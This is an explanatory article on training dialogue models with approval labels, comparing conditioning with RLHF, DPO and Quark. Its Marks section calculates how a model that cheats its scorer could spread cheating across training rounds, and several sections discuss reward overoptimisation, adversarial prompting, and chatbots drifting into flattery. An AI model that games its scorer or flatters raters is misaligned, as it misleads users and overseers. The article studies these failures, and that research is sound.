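# Conditioning dialogue language models on human approval labels

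## How chatbots learn from human feedback

A chatbot is a language model (a neural network that produces text) trained to hold a conversation. As part of this training, people judge responses, and developers use the judgements to make well-liked responses more common. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network learns to score responses as people would, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score highly.

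Developers can also train a chatbot on human feedback without maximising a reward, which is simpler than the standard methods. They give each training response an approval label that records how people rated it, then train the model to predict responses from both the conversation and the label. When the chatbot is in use, they supply the label for "good". A model trained this way is called an approval-conditioned model. The idea came from work on steering the style of generated text and on game-playing agents.

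### From predicting text to imitating good answers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of each true next token, summed over the text. A true token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. To generate text, the system draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

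This procedure doesn't account for what a user wants. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch, because training captures the statistics of text while the user has a different goal. Developers often cannot write that goal as a formula. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a funny response, since nobody has an objective rule for scoring humor.

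Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model to predict text token by token, but on examples of the kind of responses its developers want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 this way, using about 13,000 training prompts and demonstrations written by hired labellers. SFT works well as a first step, but someone has to write every good answer, and the method makes no use of bad ones.

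### The forms approval takes

Judging an answer usually takes less effort than writing one. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) covers the main ways people can express such judgements. A binary judgement, such as a thumbs up or down, marks a single response as good or bad. A numeric rating puts it on a scale, such as one to five stars. A rater can also score qualities such as fluency and relevance separately. In a comparison, the rater picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt or ranks them all. A rater can also write a comment that explains what is wrong with a response or how to fix it.

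Simple marks, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, are easy to collect and train on, but they carry little information. A thumbs down doesn't show whether the problem was the facts or the tone. Numeric ratings add detail but are less consistent, because raters find it hard to reduce a complicated response to one number and different people use the scale differently. Comparisons between responses tend to be easier for people to make, but they record only which response was better, not whether it was good. Written comments hold the most detail but are the hardest to turn into a training signal.

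Developers can also infer approval without asking for it. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, researchers put chatbots online for open-ended conversation and looked for signs of approval in users' replies, such as laughter and positive sentiment.

Human feedback is noisy whatever form it takes. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions.

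The most direct use of such judgements is filtered fine-tuning, which means running SFT on the well-rated responses and discarding the rest. *Bridging the Gap* traces its use in dialogue back to 2017, when one group trained a question-answering chatbot on only those of its answers that people had marked correct. The discarded responses cost money to rate, and they contain information about what people dislike. RLHF and approval conditioning both use that information.

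### RLHF in three steps

RLHF normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT. The first step is to collect comparisons. In the OpenAI project, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

The second step is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other. With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a gap of two points it is about 88%. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the other and $\sigma$ for the logistic function that converts the gap into a probability, the loss for one pair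 is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Only the differences between scores matter here, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

In the third step the chatbot trains against the reward model. It receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (OpenAI used one named proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. No human takes part in this loop. The training maximises

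$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the chatbot's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model: it is the average, over responses the chatbot now produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. A response that is now ten times as probable as before adds about 2.3β to the cost. With a large β the chatbot stays close to where it began, and with a small β it is free to chase the score.

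The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time for the new labellers, against 72.4% for those they had trained on. If a chatbot is trained hard to maximise its score, it will produce responses that the reward model overrates, and beyond some point the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Ouyang and colleagues use the penalty to limit this overoptimisation. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* used the same kind of penalty to keep its chatbot close to a pre-trained language model.

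The pipeline worked well for its time. Labellers preferred the largest model trained this way, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that these were the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. However, a second set of labellers who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

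Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution that links a response's reward to the change in its probability. Developers can therefore substitute that change for the reward and train the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The starting model stays in the formula as a reference, which implicitly imposes the KL constraint, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

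### Putting the rating in the input

Approval conditioning puts each response's approval label in the model's input, whereas RLHF and DPO train the model to increase approval. Suppose a user asked how to remove a wine stain, and the log holds two answers, the first with a thumbs up and the second with a thumbs down. Filtered fine-tuning trains only on the first. DPO trains on the contrast between them. An approval-conditioned model trains on both by ordinary next-token prediction, with the conversation and a label placed before each answer, "good" for the first and "bad" for the second. The label can be a special token for good or bad text, which some work uses from pretraining onwards, or a list of attribute scores.

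A control token is a symbol or short string that tells a model which kind of text to produce, and such tokens were in use before they were applied to approval. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a language model of 1.63 billion parameters on text with codes in front of it. The codes came from the data itself, with one for Wikipedia articles and another for posts from each internet forum. Product reviews also carried their star rating. The model learned the probability of a text given its code, rather than the probability of the text alone, and the loss was otherwise unchanged. When given a rating of 5.0, the model wrote a review calling a hair product the best thing the imagined reviewer had used, and with a rating of 1.0 it wrote a complaint about a flimsy case.

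The star rating looks very much like an approval label, but it recorded what the reviewer thought of the product, so a badly written rave and a well-written one got the same five stars. Keskar and colleagues also warned that the model learns only which text tends to go with which code, not whether that association is right or wrong. The same warning applies when the code stands for human approval.

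In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the technique to dialogue. To control how often a chit-chat model asked questions, they gave it an extra input with eleven possible values. They paired each value with training examples of which a fixed share contained a question mark, from none at the lowest value to all at the highest. After training, moving the input from the lowest value to the highest raised the share of responses with a question from 1.40% to 97.72%. The method failed on other attributes. When the input represented how closely a response related to the user's last message, the model learned only a very weak connection, and control of repetition failed because the data held too few repetitive examples. See and colleagues concluded that such a model can learn simple features of the response but not relations between the response and what came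 before it. This is a problem for conditioning on approval, since whether people like an answer depends a great deal on the question. However, their model was a small recurrent network, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

Crowdworkers in that study chatted with the models at the end and rated them. At the most engaging setting, 65.7% of the models' responses contained questions, compared with 28.8% in the dataset's human conversations. The researchers found the setting people liked by trial. Approval labels make this search unnecessary because the model is conditioned directly on whether people liked a response, rather than on an intermediate attribute such as question-asking.

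### Asking for a high score

Reinforcement learning has a version of the same idea. Its usual algorithms learn to predict how much reward an action will bring and choose actions accordingly, but *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposes giving the network the desired reward as an input. After an agent acts, any stretch of the record of its actions and rewards can serve as a training example. The input is a command of the form "get this much reward in this much time", filled in with the reward and duration of that stretch, and the correct output is the recorded actions. The network learns from these examples by ordinary supervised learning. A single run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million of them, one for each pair of start and end points. The user can then ask for more reward than the agent has ever obtained and hope that the network generalises.

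*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), written at the same time, explains the central insight. Actions that led to a mediocre result are poor examples of how to do well but perfect examples of how to get a mediocre result, so a model can learn from all the data if its input includes the result. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the day.

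The version that drew most attention used the same kind of network as modern chatbots. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style model on recorded games and simulated robot movements, written as a sequence in which each action follows the current state and the return, meaning the total reward still to come. To use the model, they entered the return they wanted and, after every step, subtracted the reward just received. On some tasks, the model's actual returns closely tracked the requested ones, and in one Atari game it sometimes did better than any run in its data. It matched or beat the specialised algorithms of the time on most benchmarks.

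Chen and colleagues also ran the comparison most relevant to chatbots, training a model to imitate only the best-scoring part of the data, which is the counterpart of filtered fine-tuning. On the robot tasks, where data was plentiful, imitating the top 10% scored 56.7 on average and Decision Transformer scored 56.1, so the label didn't help. On Atari, they used only 1% of the available recordings. In the game Breakout, Decision Transformer scored 267.5, against 28.5 for imitating the top 10% and 138.9 for imitating everything. The scores varied widely between training runs, and in one of the four games imitating everything scored slightly higher than Decision Transformer. Still, poor examples seem worth keeping when good ones are scarce.

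These results may not carry over fully to dialogue. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the approach's central limitation as difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means joining the good opening of one recorded attempt to the good ending of another. This should be less of a problem for a chatbot trained on a rating for each response than for one trained on a single rating for a long conversation. A more basic difference from games is that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one person's opinion on one occasion rather than an exact score.

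The first question is whether asking a chatbot for a "good" response produces responses people like better. If it does, the next is how the method compares with RLHF and DPO, which can use the same human judgements. A third is whether it is safer. Chen and colleagues suspected that their model needed no counterpart to the KL penalty because it never optimised against a learned estimate of value, whose errors it could have exploited. An approval-conditioned chatbot may likewise avoid exploiting errors in a reward model, but it has no protection against errors in the approval itself, so it will reproduce flattery if people rated flattery highly.

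## Training a model on labelled text

Approval conditioning needs a set of conversations in which every response has a score. The scores can come from people or from a program that imitates their judgements.

### The basic algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. Score every response in the training set.
2. Turn each score into a control token. Developers can set a threshold, so that responses scoring above it get a "good" token and the rest get a "bad" one. Or they can sort the responses by score, cut the list into equal parts called quantiles, and give each quantile its own token.
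3. Put the token into the model's input along with the conversation.
4. Train the model to predict the response.
5. When the chatbot is in use, supply the token for the highest scores and generate a response.

Writing $x$ for the conversation, $c$ for the control token and $y$ for the response, the loss in step 4 is

$$-\log p(y\mid x,c)\;=\;-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,c,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This is the SFT loss with $c$ added to the input.

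In the wine-stain example, the model receives a single piece of text made up of the "good" token, then the question "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and then the answer "Blot it with a cloth, then rinse it in cold water." Only the answer counts towards the loss. Another training example has the "bad" token, the same question and the answer "Rub it hard with hot water."

Training with this loss makes the good answer more probable after the good token and the bad answer more probable after the bad token, without favouring either. A single network learns from both answers, so it can learn grammar and facts about laundry from either. It learns to respond differently to the two tokens only because this helps it predict the answers.

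The label improves the model's predictions only slightly. On average, it can't lower the loss on a response by more than its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label is in advance. With two equally common label tokens, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If a response has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 each, knowing the label lowers the total loss by less than 1% on average. A model can therefore predict text very well while making little use of the label, which may partly explain why See and colleagues' chatbot failed to learn some of its control inputs.

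### Thresholds, bins and sentences

With a strict threshold, the responses labelled "good" are better, but there are fewer of them. If only 5% of responses pass, a set of 13,000 rated responses contains 650 good ones, and the label's entropy drops to about 0.20 nats. A loose threshold gives the model plenty of examples, but many are mediocre, so the model will produce mediocre responses when asked for good ones.

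Using five quantiles avoids a shortage of data for any token, because each token gets a fifth of the data. However, the tokens then only rank answers relative to each other, so the top fifth of a poor set may still be poor. A threshold can define "good" by a fixed standard.

More quantiles make the top one more selective. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used quantile labels to make a language model less toxic, and found that adding quantiles lowered toxicity further but slightly reduced language quality. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports similar evidence from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. It put a quality score in front of each document. With fine-grained scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion, but coarse scores made no noticeable difference. That experiment measured how fast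 the model learned, not how well its output could be controlled, but it also suggests that a plain good/bad split wastes information when a finer score is available.

Developers can label whole responses or individual sentences. People usually rate whole responses, so an answer with nine accurate sentences and one false one gets a single label, and the model needs many examples to learn which part the raters disliked. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that labelling each sentence or line of code worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. The documents were web texts and code files, which are often longer than a chatbot's answers, so the gain in dialogue may be smaller. Sentence labels also need an automatic scorer, since few users will rate an answer one sentence at a time.

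When labels appear throughout a text, the model learns to predict them too, so it could produce a "bad" token halfway through an answer and continue in that style. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of that token to zero during generation.

Some training text can be left unlabelled. Korbak and colleagues left the token off a random 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's general ability and had a negligible effect on how well it avoided bad text. MeCo, a method from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), puts each document's web address in front of the text for the first 90% of training and uses plain text for the last 10%, according to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025). One reason to include unlabelled text comes from *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which found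 in experiments with artificial grammars that models trained with metadata in front of the text became worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though the deficit disappeared with longer prompts.

Adding new tokens also disrupts an existing model, because it has not been trained to use them. Korbak and colleagues started each new token with the average of the existing tokens' internal representations plus a little noise, but performance still dropped noticeably over the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. Few collections of rated conversations are that large, so a chatbot developer may do better to write the label in ordinary words.

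### Labels from the start of pretraining

Korbak and colleagues compared training on labelled text with four other ways of using the same scores. They applied the scores during pretraining because a model that learns to reproduce insults and private data may be hard to correct later. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which was small even by 2023 standards.

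Each of the three tasks had its own automatic scorer. In the toxicity task, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. In the privacy task, the program Scrubadub counted personal details such as names, email addresses and social security numbers. In the coding task, a style checker counted violations of PEP8, the standard style guide for Python. The first two tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, and the third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

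The thresholds for counting as good were strict. In the privacy and coding tasks, a sentence or line had to contain no violations. In the toxicity task, Detoxify's estimate of the probability of toxicity had to be roughly 0.06% or lower, and only about 5% of sentences qualified. The other 95% got the "bad" token, although most of them were ordinary, harmless sentences.

The five methods were:

- Conditional training, the paper's name for training on labelled text, keeps everything and marks each sentence or line as good or bad.
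- Filtering discards documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of well-scored text as usual, but lowers the probability of every token in badly scored text.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the training signal from each sentence by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is its score and $\beta$ sets how much the score matters.
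- Advantage-weighted regression is similar, but uses the difference between the actual score and a score that the network predicts.

Korbak and colleagues also trained a baseline model on the same text without scores. To test each model, they generated 4,096 samples and scored them with the program that had scored the training data. To measure general ability, they used the KL divergence to compare how closely the model's output distribution matched that of GPT-3, a much larger model.

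Conditional training cut the average toxicity score by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and beat every other method on both measures for that task. It was the only method that no other method beat on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. Its scores were still improving when training ended.

Filtering was the closest competitor and produced the cleanest code, but in the privacy and coding tasks it lost more general ability than any other method. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but poorly in the other tasks. The two regression methods barely improved on the baseline. In the toxicity task, scores ran from −1 to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so reward-weighted regression still trained the model to imitate even the most toxic sentence, with 37% of the weight given to a perfectly clean one.

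Results on other tests of ability were more mixed. Conditional training slightly beat the baseline at predicting the last word of a passage, and it came closest to the baseline on a set of language-understanding tasks. On programming problems it did worse than the baseline, and only filtering matched the baseline, on one of the two measures. Conditional training also produced somewhat less varied samples.

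The researchers then attacked the models with prompts that InstructGPT wrote to draw out bad text. Over ten rounds, they gave it the most effective prompts as examples for writing more. Conditional training and filtering held up best overall, although unlikelihood training was by far the most robust against toxicity. Every model kept getting worse as the attacks improved, with no sign of levelling off. A determined user can therefore still get bad text from a model conditioned on a "good" token, though the token makes it less likely.

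In the last experiment, Korbak and colleagues compared labelling from the start with labelling later. They took the baseline model after 50% or 90% of its training and used labelled text for the remainder. In the privacy task, where lower scores are better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. The attacks needed ten rounds to damage the model with labels throughout as much as they damaged a fine-tuned model in one round.

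Korbak and colleagues conclude that pretraining should use feedback from the start. But the models that started early also saw more labelled text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of starting early from that of having more labels. It also doesn't show that conditional training beats RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because the results they got weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

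The study provides less evidence about dialogue than its title might suggest, because all the labels came from automatic scorers and none of the tasks was a conversation. It also used the same scorer for training and testing, so a model could improve its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. The most important limitation is that helpfulness often depends on facts outside the conversation, whereas toxic words and badly formatted code are visible in the text itself, like the question marks that See and colleagues' chatbot learned to control.

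### Safety and quality tags since 2023

Korbak and colleagues note that Google got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2 (2023) by adding control tokens to only a fraction of its pretraining data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested the approach more fully in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as Korbak's, and used other language models to score web text for harmfulness. They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, so that the tags amounted to 5% of each passage's length.

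Their method uses the warning tag to filter partial answers during generation, rather than prompting the model for "good" text. A search procedure keeps several partial answers, uses the model itself to estimate how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the half with the highest probability.

Maini and colleagues tested whether this safety survived further training. They fine-tuned each model on harmless maths problems, which often weakens a model's refusals, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The model complied about 8% of the time if the tag had been present since pretraining, and about 30% if the tag first appeared in fine-tuning. This fits Korbak's result, but the timing of the tag may not account for the whole gap. The 8% figure matches the full training recipe, which also included rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals and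 moral lessons. Without the tag, these additions together cut compliance from 38.8% to 20.0%.

The study also found that a model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This supports keeping bad examples and marking them rather than filtering them out.

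In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, several of the same researchers (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether starting earlier is always better. They trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then added the tags, rewritten text and refusals. The model that had seen tags from the start was safest when they generated text with the tag-based search. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% often worked better, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before any fine-tuning. Models that started earlier again saw more of the safety data, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of that data, so timing probably matters in its own right.

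Korbak's finding has therefore held up in part. Models that will rely on a tag at generation time seem to benefit from seeing it early in training, even at fourteen times the size of the original model. The broader claim that all safety training should start at the beginning of pretraining looks too simple. None of this later work repeats the original experiment, because its tags mark only harmful text and sit inside the passage, and the data differs in other ways too.

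The argument against throwing data away has become stronger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered web text with the unfiltered pool it came from and found that, with enough computing power, training on the unfiltered pool gave the best results. The experiment didn't involve labels, but it suggests that large models can learn from poor text without much harm.

### Repeated rounds

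All of these methods use a fixed set of text, which limits the quality that the top label can represent. If the best tenth of the responses are only fairly good, a model conditioned on "top tenth" will usually give fairly good responses. Lu and colleagues' method, Quark (short for "quantized reward konditioning"), addresses this limit by having the model produce new responses, scoring them and adding them to the training data.

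Quark starts with a pretrained language model, a set of prompts and a scoring program. The model writes a response to each prompt, and the program scores them. Quark then repeats three steps:

1. Sort all the responses so far by score, divide them into quantiles and give each quantile a token.
2. Train the model on every quantile, with the matching token in front of each prompt.
3. Generate new responses using the top token, score them and add them to the pool.

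The training in step 2 maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)\;-\;\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big),$$

averaged over the data, where $r_k$ is the token for quantile $k$, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The first term is the basic algorithm's loss with the sign reversed. The second is a KL penalty, but it differs from the one in RLHF. It puts the original model first, so it mainly penalises the new model for giving too little probability to words the original would have used. Quark also computes it exactly at every token, across the whole vocabulary.

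New samples change the meaning of the top label. Suppose the first pool has 100 responses, scored from 1 to 100, and is divided into five quantiles. The top quantile runs from 81 to 100 and averages 90.5. The model then generates 100 new responses with the top token, five at each score in that range. The pool now has 200 responses, so the top quantile holds the best 40. Its lowest score is 94 and its average is about 97. The same token now stands for higher scores than before, even though no new response has beaten the best one in the original pool. In practice some will, and the scores in the top quantile can keep rising. Without a constraint, the process concentrates on ever higher-scoring responses.

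The new samples need scores from outside the model. If the model generated both the responses and their scores, the training updates would cancel out on average and the model would learn nothing. For a chatbot, each round therefore needs either more human ratings or a program that predicts them. Some methods use written comments instead of scores.

### Quark against PPO

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. They also ran PPO with a KL penalty. Both methods started from GPT-2. In the main test, the models continued prompts that tend to lead to offensive text, and the reward came from Google's Perspective API, which scores toxicity automatically. The researchers generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. They repeated the test on story prompts, which the models hadn't trained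 on. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing.

| Measure (lower is better) | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Story prompts with a toxic continuation | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity on story prompts | 12.99 | 15.49 | 14.49 |

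Quark was ahead on all of these measures and needed fewer parameters and less training time than PPO. It also did best on a sentiment test, continuing negative prompts in a positive way 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO.

Human raters confirmed only part of Quark's advantage over PPO in the main test, which was measured with the automatic scorer that both methods had trained against. On the main prompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. They judged Quark's text more fluent in 28% and PPO's in 18%. On the story prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%.

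Quark did less well on a third task, reducing repetition. Raters gave its text 2.77 points, compared with 3.00 for text from unlikelihood training alone and 3.87 for text from the two methods together. A loss function can measure repetition directly, so a method that works from scores offers less benefit.

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of Quark to see which ones mattered. The table below shows the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations on a 0-to-1 scale, perplexity, and variety, which is the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct.

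| Version of Quark | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| New samples from the original model | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| New samples with random tokens | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Training on the top quantile only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Top quantile only, with no tokens | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.73 |
| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 13.29 | 0.79 |

Toxicity was about 50% higher when the new samples came from the original model than when they came from the current model conditioned on its top token. Training on the top quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity, but the text became much less fluent and varied, probably because the model overfitted to a small set of responses. Including the lower quantiles seems to keep the text fluent and varied, while the tokens keep the toxicity of those samples out of the output. The KL penalty made surprisingly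 little difference at the setting Lu and colleagues used.

Toxicity fell for every token as the rounds went on. Even the lowest token came to stand for milder text, because the quantiles are relative to a pool that keeps improving.

These experiments show that labelled training can compete with PPO on a small model and a simple target. They didn't involve dialogue or a reward learned from people's preferences. Lu and colleagues suggest studying such a reward in future work.

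### Marks's proposal

Sam Marks proposed a similar loop for a different reason in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022). He was interested in the online decision transformer, which first learns from recorded behaviour and then adds its own attempts to its training data. He suggested doing the same with any generative model, starting from human examples, and called this online generative modelling.

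Marks drew an analogy with generating pictures of cats. If a program adjusts an image to maximise a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat, the result is a strange mass of whiskers and fur. A model trained on captioned pictures and given the caption "cat" produces a normal cat. Marks hoped that asking for highly rated behaviour would likewise produce normal behaviour that happens to score well. If the people in the data never knock over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if vases don't affect the score.

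A model trained only on human examples can't do much better than the best humans, so Marks wanted further rounds. He considered three ways to set the target. Developers could ask for a fixed score, but that wouldn't lead the model to exceed it. They could favour higher scores exponentially, which he thought too close to ordinary reward maximisation. He preferred to ask for a percentile, such as the 95th, and raise the target as scores improve. Quark's top token sets the target in much the same way, at the top fifth when there are five quantiles.

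Marks expected bad behaviour to spread slowly enough for people to catch it. A commenter objected that a capable model could learn a new trick from a single success and switch to it at once. In reply, Marks described a model trained on 10,000 stored attempts and conditioned to produce attempts like the top 5%, which is 500 of them. If one of those 500 cheats the scorer, a model that always cheated would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should make cheating only slightly more likely.

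Marks is right about the first step, but the spread of cheating may not stay slow. Suppose cheating always beats honest work and the model imitates its top 5% perfectly. It then cheats in 1 of every 500 new attempts, so the next 10,000 contain 20 cheats, all of them in the top 500. By imitating those 500, the model comes to cheat 4% of the time. The next 10,000 attempts then contain 400 cheats, which raises the rate to 80%. Each full turnover of the memory multiplies the rate by 20 until cheating dominates. People have a real chance to step in, but only if they check the high-scoring attempts early and mark the cheats down.

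Marks also suggested keeping a fixed share of human examples in the data, such as half. In the same calculation, this halves the growth to a factor of 10 per turnover but doesn't stop it. The human half keeps the overall mix steady, but cheats can still fill all of the top 5%, which the model imitates when conditioned on high scores.

Marks called his safety arguments suggestive and proposed experiments to test them. One was to repeat an earlier study in which a model trained to summarise text against a fixed reward model ended up writing summaries people disliked. He wanted to know whether a model aiming at a percentile would go wrong as quickly. He also acknowledged that good and bad behaviour may differ so little that a model could slip from one to the other without warning. For example, a chatbot could move from politeness to flattery, and its ratings might rise as it did.

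## What distribution the labelled model samples from

Conditioning a chatbot on the "good" label shifts its distribution of answers, and how quickly the chatbot goes from polite to flattering depends on the strength of that shift. If a model has learned its training data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the exact shift. Real models only approximate this ideal, but the ideal makes it easy to compare approval conditioning with RLHF and filtered fine-tuning.

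### Reweighting by approval

Suppose a log holds 1,000 answers to the same question, and one person has given each a thumbs up or thumbs down. Some answers are blunt and correct, some are clear and correct, and some are flattering and wrong. The invented ratings are as follows.

| Answer | In the log | Thumbs up | Approval rate | Share of all thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 600 | 120 | 20% | 33% |
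| Clear and correct | 300 | 150 | 50% | 42% |
| Flattering and wrong | 100 | 90 | 90% | 25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | 100% |

In the training data, the "good" token comes before only the 360 approved answers. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. A perfectly trained model given this token therefore produces the blunt answer 33% of the time, the clear one 42% and the flattering one 25%.

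The general formula needs two quantities. The base distribution $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the mix of answers in the log before taking any label into account. The approval rate $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a person approves of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x,\text{good})=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\;p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{q(x)},\qquad q(x)=\sum_{y}p_0(y\mid x)\;p(\text{good}\mid x,y).$$

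The denominator $q$ is the average approval rate for the prompt, here 0.36. Asking for "good" multiplies each answer's probability by its approval rate divided by this average. The flattering answer becomes 0.9/0.36 = 2.5 times as likely, and the blunt one becomes about half as likely. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti et al., 2022) derives the same formula for agents that take a desired total reward as input. If the label is a continuous score, probability densities replace the approval rates, as in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

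People approve of the new mix of answers 50% of the time, up from 36%. In general, the average approval rate rises from $q$ to $q+\mathrm{Var}/q$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the approval rate across answers in the base distribution. Here the variance is 0.0504, so the gain is 0.0504/0.36 = 0.14. If every answer had the same approval rate, the variance would be zero and conditioning on the label would leave the distribution unchanged.

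The label affects correctness only through approval. When asked for a "bad" answer, the same model gives the blunt answer 75% of the time, the clear one 23% and the flattering one 2%, so it is correct 98% of the time, compared with 75% when asked for a "good" answer.

### The equivalent reinforcement learning problem

The same distribution is the exact solution of a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty. Let the starting model be the base distribution, let the reward be $\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, and set β to 1. Leaving out $x$ and writing $a(y)$ for the approval rate, the objective for a chatbot $\pi$ is

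$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log a(y)-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}\;=\;\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{p_0(y)\,a(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

By the formula above, $p_0(y)\,a(y)$ equals $q\,p(y\mid\text{good})$. Substituting this gives

$$\log q\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{good})\big).$$

The chatbot's distribution doesn't affect $\log q$, and the KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the chatbot samples from $p(y\mid\text{good})$. In the example, the highest score is log 0.36, or −1.02. A chatbot that keeps the base distribution scores −1.18, and one that always flatters scores −2.41, because the penalty for never giving the other answers is much larger than the gain in approval.

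*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for models conditioned on written feedback. It also explains that developers would use supervised training to reach the optimum because training on labelled text requires only ratings, which they can collect from people. The reinforcement learning version requires the logarithm of the exact probability that an answer will win approval as its reward, and developers can't calculate that probability with human raters.

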